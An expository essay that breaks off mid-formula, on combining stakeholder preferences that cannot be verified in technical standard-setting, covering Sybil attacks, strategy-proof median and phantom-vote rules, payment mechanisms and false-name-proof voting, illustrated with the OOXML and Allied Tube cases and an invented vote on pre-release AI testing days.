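# Aggregating stakeholder preferences that cannot be verified: voting, weighting and signalling in decisions on technical standards

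## What about a stakeholder's preference cannot be verified?

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules for a product, process or service, such as the dimensions of a bolt, the format of a text file, or the kinds of pipe that may carry wires through a wall. The people and organisations with an interest in a standard seldom agree on what it should contain. Social choice theory, a field between economics and mathematics, studies how to combine conflicting preferences into one decision. Its classical models start from a known list of voters, which standard-setters often don't have. Standard-setters can also check little of what participants tell them about themselves.

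The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) coordinate standard-setting worldwide. Their *ISO and IEC recommended practices for standardization by national bodies* (2019) defines a standard as a consensus-based document, approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. Nobody has to follow a standard unless a law or a contract cites it. *The ‘Standard’ in the GATT/WTO TBT Agreements* explains that the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade also treats compliance with a standard as voluntary, unlike compliance with a "technical regulation", which is mandatory.

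A vote inside a private association can determine what gets built, even when the resulting standard is called voluntary. The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, publishes the National Electrical Code. Many state and local governments adopt the code into law with little or no change, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Certification laboratories normally will not list a product that does not meet the code, and many insurers refuse to cover a building that does not comply with it.

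A stakeholder is a person or organisation that a standard affects or that must carry it out. A preference is a stakeholder's ranking of the options from best to worst, and a voting rule is a fixed procedure that turns stated preferences into one decision. The status quo is the rule that stays in force if no proposal passes. In *Vulnerabilities that arise from poor governance in Distributed Ledger Technologies*, Manzano Kharman and Sanders (2024) list stakeholders and voters separately, because a decision may affect people who have no vote in it. They also separate who may vote from how much power each voter gets.

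A voting rule uses only the preferences that voters state. A decision-maker may be unable to check whether a stated position comes from one actor or ten (uniqueness), whether the standard affects that actor (standing), whether the actor wants what it claims to want (sincerity), and how much it cares (intensity). A preference is unverifiable if at least one of these cannot be checked, and in practice several usually cannot.

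### Uniqueness and standing

In August 2007 a working group of the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) voted on whether Sweden should back OOXML, Microsoft's format for office documents, as an international standard. The format won by 25 votes to six, with three abstentions. Within days SIS annulled the result because it had evidence that one participant had voted more than once (The Register, *SIS nixes OOXML approval*, 2007). SIS allowed each enterprise only one vote, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*. One extra vote could not have overturned a margin of 19. SIS gave the duplicate vote as its only reason, although critics had more serious complaints about the ballot. It had no time to repeat the vote, so Sweden abstained from the international one.

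SIS could catch the duplicate because it knew which enterprises had registered. An open online process has no such register, so one actor can take part under many identities to gain influence, which is called a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) showed that without a central authority such attacks are always possible, except under unrealistic assumptions about how equal participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

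Sometimes an attacker can inflate a comment count without needing any identities. Regulations.gov, the website on which the US public comments on proposed federal rules, used to let anyone who attached a file declare how many people or organisations the comment represented. The site then added that number, up to 999,999, to the public tally. In *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, Marcum and Haddad (2026) report that when they tried this on one set of proposals, the count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September 2026 but did not correct the old totals. A maintenance order for a single Airbus Canada aircraft model, the sort of document that usually draws a handful of comments, still shows 656,575 comments received and 4 posted. Marcum and Haddad cannot prove that anyone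 inflated the figure, though they can think of no other explanation. They also found large gaps between comments received and posted that had an innocent cause, since some agencies post one sample letter to represent thousands of identical ones.

A real name on a comment does not prove that the named person sent it, either. In 2025 the air pollution authority for much of Southern California considered rules that would have put fees on gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company's advocacy platform, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after AI-generated flood of comments* (2026). The authority's staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders. Five replied, and three said they knew nothing of the letters. CiviClick's chief executive suggested that they had forgotten,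 and denied that AI had written the letters in this campaign. The board rejected the rules by 7 votes to 5, as Canary Media reported. Although the authority had the senders' contact details, five replies were too few to estimate how many letters were false, and it declined to draw a conclusion.

Standing, or whether someone counts as a stakeholder at all, raises a different difficulty because the usual definitions let people vouch for themselves. ISO/IEC's definition includes anyone who can "perceive itself to be affected" by a standard. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for all affected actors, which will often include the public. A broad definition is useful because a committee that picks its own stakeholders will tend to overlook people it has never met, but almost anyone could qualify under it.

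The *Allied Tube* case shows how far a participant can go to pack a vote. In 1980 a manufacturer of plastic conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings, asked the fire protection association to approve its product alongside steel. A simple majority of the members present at the annual meeting would decide. Steel interests recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and paid more than $100,000 for their membership, registration and attendance. Allied Tube, the largest American producer of steel conduit, brought 155 of them, including employees of two divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a national sales director. Group leaders directed the voting by walkie-talkie. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, everyone else in the room favoured plastic by 390 to 164.

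Every one of those recruits would have passed an identity check, since each was a separate person with a valid membership. But they all acted on one instruction, so the steel group controlled hundreds of votes while formally complying with a rule of one vote per person. The association's board refused to overturn the result on the ground that the group had circumvented its rules without breaking them.

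The Swedish ballot drew a similar accusation. Several Microsoft partner firms had taken no part in the earlier discussions, then paid the admission fee and backed the format, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). Patrik Fältström, a Swedish internet pioneer, accused Microsoft of bringing them in for the vote. But late arrival is weak evidence about a firm's standing, since a Microsoft partner plausibly has a stake in a Microsoft format, perhaps a larger one than some of the regular participants.

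### Sincerity and intensity

The Swedish partners' votes were suspect because somebody might have paid for them. A Microsoft manager described a promise that an employee of the company's Swedish arm had made to two partners. Another manager, Tom Robertson, said that somebody had also promised money, according to *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (BetaNews, 2007). Robertson added that the company withdrew the offer once managers learned of it and that it did not affect the outcome. That may well be true, but an outsider cannot tell whether a partner voted for the format out of conviction or for the sake of its relationship with Microsoft, and the partner may not be certain either.

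Even a long trial may reveal mixed motives. Allied Tube conceded that it had a financial interest in keeping plastic out of the code, but the jury found that it had acted at least partly on a genuine belief that plastic conduit was unsafe. A chair who counts raised hands has no trial evidence to draw on. Even without a bribe, a voter may exaggerate to get a better result, unless the voting rule is strategy-proof, meaning that no voter can gain by misreporting a preference.

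Intensity is even harder to verify, because there is no obvious fact to investigate. Two voters can hold the same position even though one would barely notice losing and the other would go out of business, and a show of hands counts them equally. Manzano Kharman and Sanders distinguish ordinal ballots, which record only the order in which a voter ranks the options, from cardinal ballots, which also record how much more the voter prefers one option to another. A cardinal ballot collects intensity only as another claim by the voter, and any voter can claim the maximum.

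Committees that work by consensus look for persistence instead. ISO/IEC defines consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition" on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned, and the committee's leadership judges whether an objection meets that description. Keeping up an objection through months of meetings takes time, so it is somewhat better evidence of how strong a preference is than a number on a form. However, a company with a standards department can spare that time more easily than a volunteer can.

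Money has the same defect to a greater degree. In the conduit case, the jury valued the plastic manufacturer's lost profits at $3.8 million, and the steel group's spending on recruits shows that it cared too. Both amounts depend on the size of the business as well as on how strongly it felt. The association's members also included firefighters, who would have to enter the burning buildings, and nobody put a figure on how much the question mattered to them.

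### Preferences and factual claims

A position on a standard usually combines a preference with a claim about the world. A company that asks for a shorter safety test may mean both that it wants less testing and that more testing finds nothing. Later events can support or refute the claim, but they cannot refute the preference.

The steel producers wanted to keep a competitor out of the code, and they also held that the competitor's product was dangerous. In 1980 there was a scientific basis for concern that plastic conduit might burn and give off toxic fumes during fires in high-rise buildings. A laboratory can test for this by burning a pipe and measuring the fumes, regardless of who raised the concern or why. The association went on to approve plastic conduit for buildings of less than three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987. Those approvals are weaker evidence about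 safety than measurements from fires would be, because they are further decisions by the same association.

Separating the two parts lets a committee record whose claims held up, even if it never learns whose stated preferences were sincere. But the decision often determines what anyone can observe. The Southern California authority estimated that its rules would avert nearly 2,500 premature deaths. Its board rejected the rules, so nobody will find out whether the estimate was right. Likewise, if a standard ends a test after ten days, nobody learns what the eleventh day would have shown unless someone keeps testing.

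### How many days of outside testing?

An invented example helps show the role of the voting rule. Suppose that a standard must fix how many days of access evaluators who do not work for the developer get to an AI model before its release. The status quo is 10 days. Seven stakeholders take part, in a much simpler arrangement than real AI standards processes. Each has an ideal number of days and prefers outcomes closer to that number. A stakeholder's budget weight is its percentage share of the seven budgets combined.

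| Stakeholder | Ideal days | Bodies, running total | Budget weight | Budget weight, running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 10 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Developer B | 20 | 2 | 25 | 85 |
| Developer C | 30 | 3 | 10 | 95 |
| Auditor D | 45 | 4 | 2 | 97 |
| University E | 60 | 5 | 1 | 98 |
| Campaign group F | 90 | 6 | 1 | 99 |
| Campaign group G | 120 | 7 | 1 | 100 |

The median voting rule orders the ideals from lowest to highest, adds up their weights, and selects the ideal at which the running total passes half the total weight. If every body counts once, the total is 7 and the running total passes 3.5 at auditor D, so the standard becomes 45 days. If bodies are weighted by budget, the total is 100 and developer A's 60 passes 50 in the first row, so the standard stays at 10 days.

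The two calculations use the same ideals and the same rule. They differ only in the weights, which determine whether evaluators get 45 days or the 10 they already had.

All four gaps appear in the table. Groups F and G may share a funder and staff, in which case the seven rows describe six actors. University E's only stake may be an interest in publishing the results. Auditor D may bill by the day and so prefer 45 days whatever the test results. No column records how much anyone cares, and a developer with 60 per cent of the money could be close to indifferent.

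Accountants can check the figures in the budget column, so it looks like the most reliable part. Many online bodies weight votes by a similar quantity, holdings of transferable digital units called tokens. Aragon, a governance software project, points out in *On Signaling and Social Pressure* that token holdings are easy to quantify and publicly visible, and the budget weights above could equally be token holdings. But a public balance does not show who controls an account, whether the standard affects that person, or what the person wants.

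Somebody therefore has to choose the weights on other grounds. Bachmann and colleagues accept that different stakeholders may warrant different weights, and argue that these should be chosen democratically, for instance by a deliberative council with expert advice. In the example, the organisers of such a council would first have to decide whether campaign groups F and G get one seat or two between them.

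## Can a voting rule make stakeholders report truthfully?

Suppose the standards body in the testing-days example knows who its seven stakeholders are, and that each has a genuine stake and votes once. It still can't check whether they report their preferences truthfully, but it wouldn't need to if it had a strategy-proof rule. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, point out that under such a rule sincerity is a voter's best strategy whatever it believes, rightly or wrongly, about the others. The body could then be confident that the outcome depended on real preferences in the way it intended.

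### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, is not strategy-proof, because a voter can sometimes get a result it prefers by hiding its first choice. Suppose the body offers 20, 60 or 90 days and breaks ties in favour of the longer period. Developers A, B and C have ideals closest to 20, auditor D and university E to 60, and campaign groups F and G to 90. If everyone votes sincerely, 20 days wins with three votes, and the other options get two each. G, whose ideal is 120 days, likes that outcome least. If G votes for 60 instead, 20 and 60 tie on three votes each and the tie-break selects 60, which G prefers to 20.

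A different rule would stop this particular misreport but allow others, as Allan Gibbard (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite (1975) independently proved. *A Topological Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2023) states their result compactly. The result applies when there is a finite list of at least three options and each voter may submit any strict ranking of them. The rule must select one winner for every possible set of rankings, and every option must win for at least one set. Such a rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is dictatorial, meaning that one particular voter's top choice always wins.

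The argument is short for two voters, Ann and Ben. For any given ballot of Ann's, Ben's menu is the set of options he can make win by varying his own ballot. Under a strategy-proof rule, the winner must be Ben's favourite on the menu, since otherwise he would cast a ballot that made that favourite win. One can also show that an option wins if both voters rank it first, that Ann's top choice is always on the menu, and that the menu depends only on her top choice. Suppose Ann's top choice is x, and the menu contains x and y but not z. If Ben ranks z first and y second, y wins. But if Ann prefers z to y, she would do better to rank z first, because both ballots would then have z on top and z would win. A strategy-proof rule therefore cannot produce such a menu, so Ben's menu must contain either Ann's top choice alone or every option. A similar argument shows that it cannot switch between the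 two as Ann's top choice changes. Ann is therefore a dictator if the menu always contains only her top choice, and Ben is a dictator if it always contains every option. Induction extends the result to any number of voters.

The theorem does not cover votes between two options, where nobody gains by lying under simple majority rule. The 1980 vote on plastic conduit had only two options, so the steel producers could not gain by misreporting their preference and recruited more voters instead.

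Asking for more detail on the ballot, such as how strongly stakeholders feel, doesn't help, because Gibbard's 1973 result also applies to ballots on which voters give scores. If the body instead draws one ballot at random and adopts its first choice, everyone has equal influence and nobody gains by lying. But in the example, this would give a one-in-seven chance of 120 days and the same chance of staying at 10. Gibbard, who studied the method in 1977, thought it left too much to luck.

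The theorem shows only that a profitable lie exists for some set of preferences. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (2011) shows that a random false ballot from a random voter succeeds with more than negligible probability, unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or almost never selects one of the three options. That probability may still be small, and a real voter has to work out which lie would help. G needed to know that 60 days was one vote short of a tie. Few voters in a large public election know anything like that, but members of a standards committee may have learned it by listening to each other for months before the vote.

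A lie isn't always bad for the group, either. Four of the seven stakeholders prefer 60 days to 20, so G's false vote produced an outcome that a majority liked better. But the body can't tell from the ballots whether this has happened, because a tactical vote for 60 looks the same as a sincere one.

### Options on a line

Gibbard and Satterthwaite allowed voters to hold any ranking. When the options are quantities, many rankings are implausible. A developer whose ideal is 10 days of testing is unlikely to prefer 120 days to 20. As *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) recounts, the economist Duncan Black observed in 1948 that people choosing a quantity usually have one ideal value and like the result less the further it moves from that value. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. Satisfaction may fall faster on one side of the peak than on the other.

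If all voters have single-peaked preferences along the same line, the median is strategy-proof. In the example, the median is D's ideal of 45 days, so D has no reason to lie. Developer B, whose ideal is 20, would like a lower median, but reporting any other number up to 45 leaves the median unchanged, and reporting more than 45 raises it. The same reasoning applies in reverse to E, F and G. It holds whether or not the other voters report honestly.

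Groups cannot gain by coordinating their reports either. If E, F and G all claimed to want 365 days, the median would stay at 45 because four of the seven reports would still be 45 or lower. To raise it, they would need help from D or a developer, any of whom would be worse off with a higher median. The median would also beat any alternative in a head-to-head vote. D, E, F and G would back 45 days against anything lower, and A, B, C and D would back it against anything higher.

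The mean behaves differently, because every report moves it. With honest reports it is 53.6 days. If G claims to want 365 days instead of 120, the mean rises to 88.6, much closer to what G wants. G could get exactly 120 by claiming 585. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) notes that a single voter can move an average to any point it likes. The developers could respond to G's claim of 365 by reporting zero, but this would only lower the mean to 80, because they can't report a negative number of days.

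A cap on the answers limits exaggeration but does not remove the motive for it. Suppose nobody may report more than 120 days, and everyone exaggerates as far as it helps. A, B, C and D then report 0, while E, F and G report 120. The mean is 51.4 days, and nobody's ideal can be inferred from the reports.

Under a strategy-proof rule, a stakeholder can't get a better result by lying, but lying won't necessarily get it a worse one. Under the median rule, G gets 45 days whether it reports 120 or 365, so it might report 365 to impress its supporters. The result would be just as sound, but the body would be wrong to publish the ballots as a record of what stakeholders want.

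Small changes in procedure can also bring back the motive to lie. Suppose E withdraws, leaving six voters, and the body takes the midpoint of the two middle ideals, 30 and 45, which is 37.5 days. D, who wants 45, can then claim to want 60, which moves the midpoint to exactly 45. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe the same failure with two voters. The body can avoid it by always taking the lower of the two middle numbers, or by adding one fixed number to the list so that it has an odd number of entries.

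### Phantom votes

Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed how far this idea of fixed numbers reaches. He considered rules that use only the voters' reported ideals, assuming single-peaked preferences along a known line. Such a rule is anonymous (it treats voters alike), efficient (it never selects an option if everyone prefers another) and strategy-proof if and only if it has the form

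median(p₁, …, pₙ, α₁, …, αₙ₋₁),

where the p's are the n reported ideals and the α's are n − 1 numbers that the designer fixes in advance. Researchers now call those fixed numbers phantom votes. Later work showed that Moulin did not need to assume that the rule uses only ideals, because this follows from the other conditions. If the designer gives up efficiency, the rule uses n + 1 phantoms instead, as Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, explains.

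With seven stakeholders there are six phantoms. If three are at the lowest permitted number and three at the highest, they cancel out and the result is the ordinary median of 45 days. If four are at the status quo of 10 days and two at the highest number, the result is 30 days. Any increase above 10 days now needs five supporters instead of four. If all six phantoms are at 10, a single stakeholder can block any increase. Phantoms at the status quo therefore work like a supermajority requirement. In *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation*, Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) add fictitious votes of this sort to protect against fake voters.

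The designer can also spread the phantoms evenly along the line as a rough substitute for the mean. Jennings and colleagues show that this is the only strategy-proof rule that is proportional, meaning that if every vote is at one end of the line or the other, the result divides the line in proportion to the votes. With a cap of 120 days, evenly spaced phantoms give 51.4 days in the example. This is the same result the mean gave after everybody had exaggerated, but here the stakeholders can report honestly.

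A drawback of this rule is that its result depends on the cap. If the body raises the cap from 120 to 365 days, the phantoms spread out and the result rises to 90, although no stakeholder has changed its mind. The ordinary median stays at 45 under either cap. So a body that uses evenly spaced phantoms has to agree on the cap first, and the stakeholders would have good reason to argue over it.

Strategy-proofness doesn't determine which weights to use either. A weighted median is strategy-proof, like an ordinary one, because a voter who misreports can only push the result away from its own ideal. Under the budget weights, developer A is in effect a dictator, since the other six can't change the result. Honest reporting can therefore produce either 45 days or 10, depending on the weights.

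All these results depend on single-peaked preferences, which the body can't verify either. Suppose E needs at least 60 days to learn anything useful from a test. It would rank 60 first, but it might prefer 30 days to 45, because a shorter useless test wastes less of its staff's time. Under the median rule, E could then gain by reporting 10 instead of 60, which would lower the result from 45 to 30. Such preferences are probably uncommon for a simple quantity such as days, but they are more plausible where a test has a fixed minimum length.

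### Standards with several parameters

A real standard for outside testing would also have to set how many evaluators take part, and perhaps how deeply they may inspect the model. The obvious extension is to take the median for each parameter separately. This works if stakeholders judge each parameter on its own, but parameters often interact.

Suppose D thinks that a proper evaluation takes 180 person-days, ideally four evaluators for 45 days, and mostly cares about the total. The other stakeholders want fewer people, and the median number of evaluators is two. If D honestly reports 45 days, the result is two evaluators for 45 days, or 90 person-days. If D claims to want 90 days, the median rises to E's 60 and the total to 120 person-days. D gains by misreporting, even though it has a single ideal combination and the body took a median both times.

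*Decomposability and Strategy-proofness in Multidimensional Models* (2023) describes a 2020 result about voters who rank outcomes by some measure of distance from their ideal. For these voters, separate medians are strategy-proof if and only if moving one parameter towards a voter's ideal, while the others stay fixed, never leaves that voter worse off. D's preferences break this condition because, when there are only two evaluators, reducing the number of days from 60 to D's ideal of 45 makes D worse off.

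Border and Jordan, who began this line of research in 1983, studied a standard family of smooth preferences. They found that if a voter's preferred value for one parameter can depend even slightly on the value of another, any strategy-proof rule that always adopts an ideal shared by all voters must be a dictatorship. In 1980, Moulin had already called the extension to two dimensions a difficult goal.

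Separate medians can also produce a combination that nobody wants. Suppose three stakeholders are dividing a testing budget between three hazards, and each wants to spend all of it on a different one. For each hazard, two of the three stakeholders want to spend nothing, so the median is zero and the whole budget goes unspent, even though everyone wanted to spend it.

One alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the voters' ideals. It considers all the parameters together, and a minority of voters can't move it arbitrarily far. But El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that it is not strategy-proof with two or more parameters, and that there is no fixed limit on how much closer to its ideal a voter can bring the result by lying. They add that very large gains are possible only if the lying voter's ideal is in a very precise place, and that the possible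 gain usually has a limit when there are many voters, though this second result is of little use to a committee of seven. They also warn of a vicious cycle in which voters exaggerate along the line where they disagree most and end up ignoring every other parameter. Measuring distance also requires someone to decide first how many days of testing are equivalent to one evaluator.

### Payments

None of these rules takes account of how much a stakeholder cares. Jennings and colleagues note that if voters can make payments, and can value every outcome in money, some rules are efficient, treat voters alike and are strategy-proof. The simplest is the pivotal mechanism, which the economist Edward Clarke proposed in 1971.

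Each voter states how much money a proposal is worth to them, compared with the status quo. The proposal passes if the sum is positive. A voter whose statement changes the result pays the net loss that the change imposes on everyone else. Suppose the proposal is worth +30 to P, +20 to Q and −40 to R, in thousands of dollars. The sum is +10, so it passes. Without P the sum would be −20 and the proposal would fail, so P pays 20. Without Q the sum would be −10, so Q pays 10. R's statement does not change the result, so R pays nothing.

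P's payment does not depend on how much P claims, as long as the claim is large enough to change the result. Given Q's and R's claims, the proposal passes if P claims more than 20, and P then pays 20. P gains from this only if the proposal is really worth more than 20 to it, so stating the true value gets P the better result. R can't gain by exaggerating either. Claiming −60 would block the proposal, but R would have to pay 50 to avoid a loss of 40.

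This protection fails when two voters collude. If P and Q each add 100 to their claims, the stated values are +130, +120 and −40. Without P the sum would still be +80, and without Q it would be +90, so neither changes the result, neither pays anything, and together they save 30. Even if P and Q each valued the proposal at only +1, claims of 101 would pass it without either of them paying, leaving R worse off by 40. A single actor voting under two names could do the same. Under the median, P and Q would have gained nothing by colluding.

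Collusion is probably one reason standards bodies rarely use such payments. Their members meet repeatedly, and many belong to the same trade associations, so two of them could easily agree to inflate their claims. Members would also have to disclose what a clause is worth to them, which is information their competitors would want. The money also has to go to someone outside the vote, because a refund that depended on the claims would give members a new reason to misreport them.

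The deeper objection is that claims in dollars, like the steel group's spending, partly reflect wealth. Developer A could stake a sum that would exhaust campaign group F's budget, even if F cared far more. The mechanism assumes that a dollar matters equally to everyone, which is clearly false of these seven stakeholders. It would also be hard to defend leaving R with a loss of 40 and no compensation. R would probably keep objecting, and a committee that works by consensus has to deal with sustained objections. The payments could also look improper. In both the conduit vote and the Swedish vote on Microsoft's format, critics objected to money paid or promised to voters. A charge that voters pay into a neutral fund is different, but the difference would need explaining. Quadratic voting tries to capture intensity more simply, by charging voters in credits for each extra vote.

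### Metrics and thresholds for AI systems

Bachmann and colleagues apply several of these ideas to deciding whether to authorise an AI system for a particular use. They suggest that stakeholders agree, before development begins, on what the finished system must achieve. For example, the measured bias of a tool that filters job applications might have to be below a certain level. Stakeholders then have to choose the metrics and a threshold for each.

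For the thresholds, they propose procedures based on the median, to limit the influence of outliers and strategic voting. The number of testing days is one such threshold, and the example supports their choice, since G's claim of 365 days moves the mean by 35 days but doesn't change the median. But if stakeholders treat their ideals as minimum conditions for approval, a median threshold will leave many of them dissatisfied. With a threshold of 45 days, E, F and G would all have to accept a system tested for less time than they consider necessary.

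They propose choosing the metrics by multi-winner voting, in which voters select a fixed number of candidates from a longer list. This is meant to represent each affected group fairly. The median's protection against misreporting doesn't apply here, because metrics don't lie on a line. Under many proportional rules, a group that is sure others will vote for its favourite metric can leave that metric off its own ballot and keep more influence over the remaining places.

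Bachmann and colleagues describe choosing metrics and thresholds together, with guarantees of fairness, as an open problem, and know of no earlier work on it. The problem may be hard because the parameters are linked. A stakeholder might accept a loose limit on bias if the standard also required a right of appeal, but insist on a strict limit otherwise. Its ideal threshold then depends on which metrics the others choose, so it can't truthfully give the body a single number in advance. Voting on the metrics first would help, since stakeholders would know the list when they set the thresholds, but they could then choose how to vote on metrics based on the thresholds they expected.

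Even the median of truthful reports shows only what stakeholders want. Whether 45 days is long enough to find a dangerous fault is a factual question, and a body could reward accurate answers to it separately. Bachmann and colleagues also expect that, after testing, stakeholders will dispute whether a system has met its threshold, which may call for another collective decision.

They leave open who counts as a stakeholder, which can matter more than the choice of rule. Their model of a finished AI system excludes whoever controls the system, because that party already decides how it works. If the body in the example excluded all three developers for the same reason, the four remaining ideals would be 45, 60, 90 and 120 days. Taking the lower of the middle two would then give 60 days of testing instead of 45, although every stakeholder reports honestly in both cases.

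## Can one person, one vote work without proof of identity?

The median rule gives stakeholders no reason to lie about how many days of testing they want, but it takes the list of voters as given. A stakeholder that can register under several names can pull the median toward the number it wants by reporting that number truthfully under each one.

### The case for equal votes

Counting everyone once spares a standards body from judging whose opinion deserves more weight. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May showed that majority rule is the only rule for voting between two options that meets three conditions. It treats all voters alike, so only the number of votes on each side matters. It treats both options alike, so equal numbers produce a tie. And one more vote always breaks a tie in favour of the side it joins, so the larger side always wins. Meir and colleagues call majority rule the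 only natural one to consider for such a vote.

Conitzer and Yokoo (2010) point out in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations* that majority rule also produces the greatest total benefit if every voter has the same amount at stake. The seven stakeholders in the testing-days example clearly have different amounts at stake. But the body can't verify how much each of them cares, and if it treats them as caring equally, none of them can change the result by exaggerating.

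Equal votes can also pool knowledge when the question is partly factual. Suppose the body must judge whether 10 days are enough to find a dangerous fault, and each of the seven stakeholders is right 60 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The majority will be right 71 per cent of the time. Under the budget weights, developer A decides alone, so the decision is right only 60 per cent of the time. The same happens under equal votes if A secretly controls most of the voters.

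### What extra names do to a headcount

Developer A wants 10 days. If it registers four shell companies that also ask for 10, there are 11 reports, five of them at 10, and the middle one is 20. With six shell companies, there are 13 reports, seven of them at 10, so the middle one is 10 and A gets what it wants. Campaign group G can do the same in the other direction.

| Extra names | Result if developer A adds them | Result if group G adds them |
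|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 days | 45 days |
| 2 | 30 days | 60 days |
| 4 | 20 days | 90 days |
| 6 | 10 days | 120 days |

If A and G each add six names, the result returns to 45 days. Both have wasted their effort, but neither can safely stop, because the other would then win. In practice the two sides are unlikely to add the same number of names, and the advantage goes to whichever can set up organisations faster.

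Charging voters for their influence doesn't solve the problem. The pivotal mechanism fails when two voters collude, and a single developer can do the same under two names. Suppose a proposal to shorten testing is worth $5,000 to the developer and costs everyone else a combined $40,000. Under one name, the developer would have to pay $40,000 to get it passed. If the developer instead claims a value of $50,000 under each of two names, the total is +$60,000. Removing either name would still leave +$10,000, so neither name changes the outcome and the developer pays nothing. This works whenever the claim under each name is larger than everyone else's combined opposition.

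Conitzer and Yokoo describe a similar trick in an auction of two items. Bob bids $100 for the pair, which is worth only $80 to Alice. An honest bid from her would lose, but if she bids $80 for each item under a different name, she wins both and pays $20 for each. Conitzer and Yokoo also point out that a bidder can avoid paying by abandoning a name, for instance by never again checking the email account attached to it. A body that planned to fine cheats would have the same trouble collecting.

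False names can be very cheap. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing its net-neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. The New York Attorney General's report *Fake Comments* (2021) concluded that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies spent $4.2 million on a campaign for repeal that produced about 8.5 million of these, at about 50 cents each. The campaign's marketing firms were supposed to sign up real supporters, but nearly all of them made up people's responses. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit more than 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

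The commission was free to ignore the totals because it was holding a consultation, not a vote. But a body that wanted to know what the public thought could have learned little from them. Language models make such campaigns harder to detect because they can word every comment differently, so investigators can no longer rely on searching for repeated phrases. They may instead have to ask the named senders whether they sent the comments, as staff tried to do in the Southern California case.

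### Can participants check each other?

Douceur explains why it is so difficult for an open body to catch duplicate identities without a central register. He models a network in which participants know each other only through messages. Without a trusted authority, a participant can accept a newcomer either because it has tested the newcomer itself or because others vouch for the newcomer.

A test can show that two names belong to different participants only if it sets a task that one participant could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time. But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with 60 times that participant's resources can pass as 60 people. In the example, developer A has 60 times the budget of group F and needs only seven names, including its own, to get 10 days. The tests also have to be simultaneous. Otherwise even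 a weak attacker can pass them one after another on the same computer, under as many names as it likes.

Vouching adds two weaknesses. If three existing members can admit a newcomer, three dishonest members can admit any number of invented ones. Even a single weak attacker can exploit members who do their checks at different times. If there are 30 honest members and a newcomer needs three of them to vouch, the attacker can approach ten separate groups of three, using a different name with each, and each group will honestly vouch for the identity it tested.

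Douceur therefore considers such checks unworkable in large networks. His argument applies less to a committee of seven whose members can meet, because his model excludes physical contact, which he treats as a form of central identification.

Many systems that seem to have no authority rely on one indirectly. Douceur describes a storage network that identified computers by their internet addresses, and so depended on the organisation that allocates them. He warns that a change in how addresses were issued could unintentionally undermine such a system. A standards body that gives each registered company one vote relies on the company register in the same way. If a government made it cheaper to form a company, the vote would become easier to rig.

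Even a trusted authority has difficulty telling people apart. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that each person gets only one certificate. In practice, somebody has to check by hand or in person, which can be slow and expensive. The authority also has to cancel lost and stolen certificates.

### Rules that ignore extra names

Another approach is to let people register as often as they like, but choose a voting rule under which no voter can gain by using additional identities. Such a rule is called false-name-proof. Majority rule is not false-name-proof. If one voter wants X and two want Y, the first voter can add two names and win.

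With two options, the best alternative is what Conitzer and Yokoo call the unanimity rule. If everyone votes for the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a fair coin decides. Someone who disagrees with all the others has a reason to vote once, because this forces the coin toss, but voting again makes no difference. The drawback is that a vote of 100 to 1 is also decided by a coin toss.

No such rule can do better if it treats the two options alike and never penalises people for voting. A vote of 1 to 1 must give each option a 50 per cent chance. If a vote of 2 to 1 gave the leading option a 60 per cent chance, either voter in the tied vote could gain by voting twice. A second vote therefore can't raise the chance above 50 per cent, and the same reasoning applies to every further vote. An option can have a better chance only if nobody votes against it, because its supporters then have no one to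 outvote and already get the result they want.

With more options, the rule responds even less to the votes. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (2007) shows that every rule meeting these conditions has a fixed probability of ignoring the votes and picking an option at random. Otherwise, it draws two options at random, selects one if every voter prefers it to the other, and tosses a coin if they disagree. If the seven stakeholders used this rule to choose between 10, 45 and 120 days, they would disagree about every pair, so each option would have a one-in-three chance of being chosen.

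A body that dislikes lotteries has to favour one of the options. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that if voters may hold any preferences, no rule that picks a definite winner can be false-name-proof, reward participation and treat all options alike. One rule that gives up equal treatment keeps the status quo unless every voter supports a change. Extra names don't help anyone under this rule, because one objection blocks a change however many voters support it. In the example, developer A would keep the standard at 10 days without registering any shell companies.

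### When extra names cost something

These results assume that extra names are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, assume instead that the first vote is free and each additional one costs c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the voter. If both options have at least one vote, their rule gives the leading option a probability of

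½ + c × (its lead in votes),

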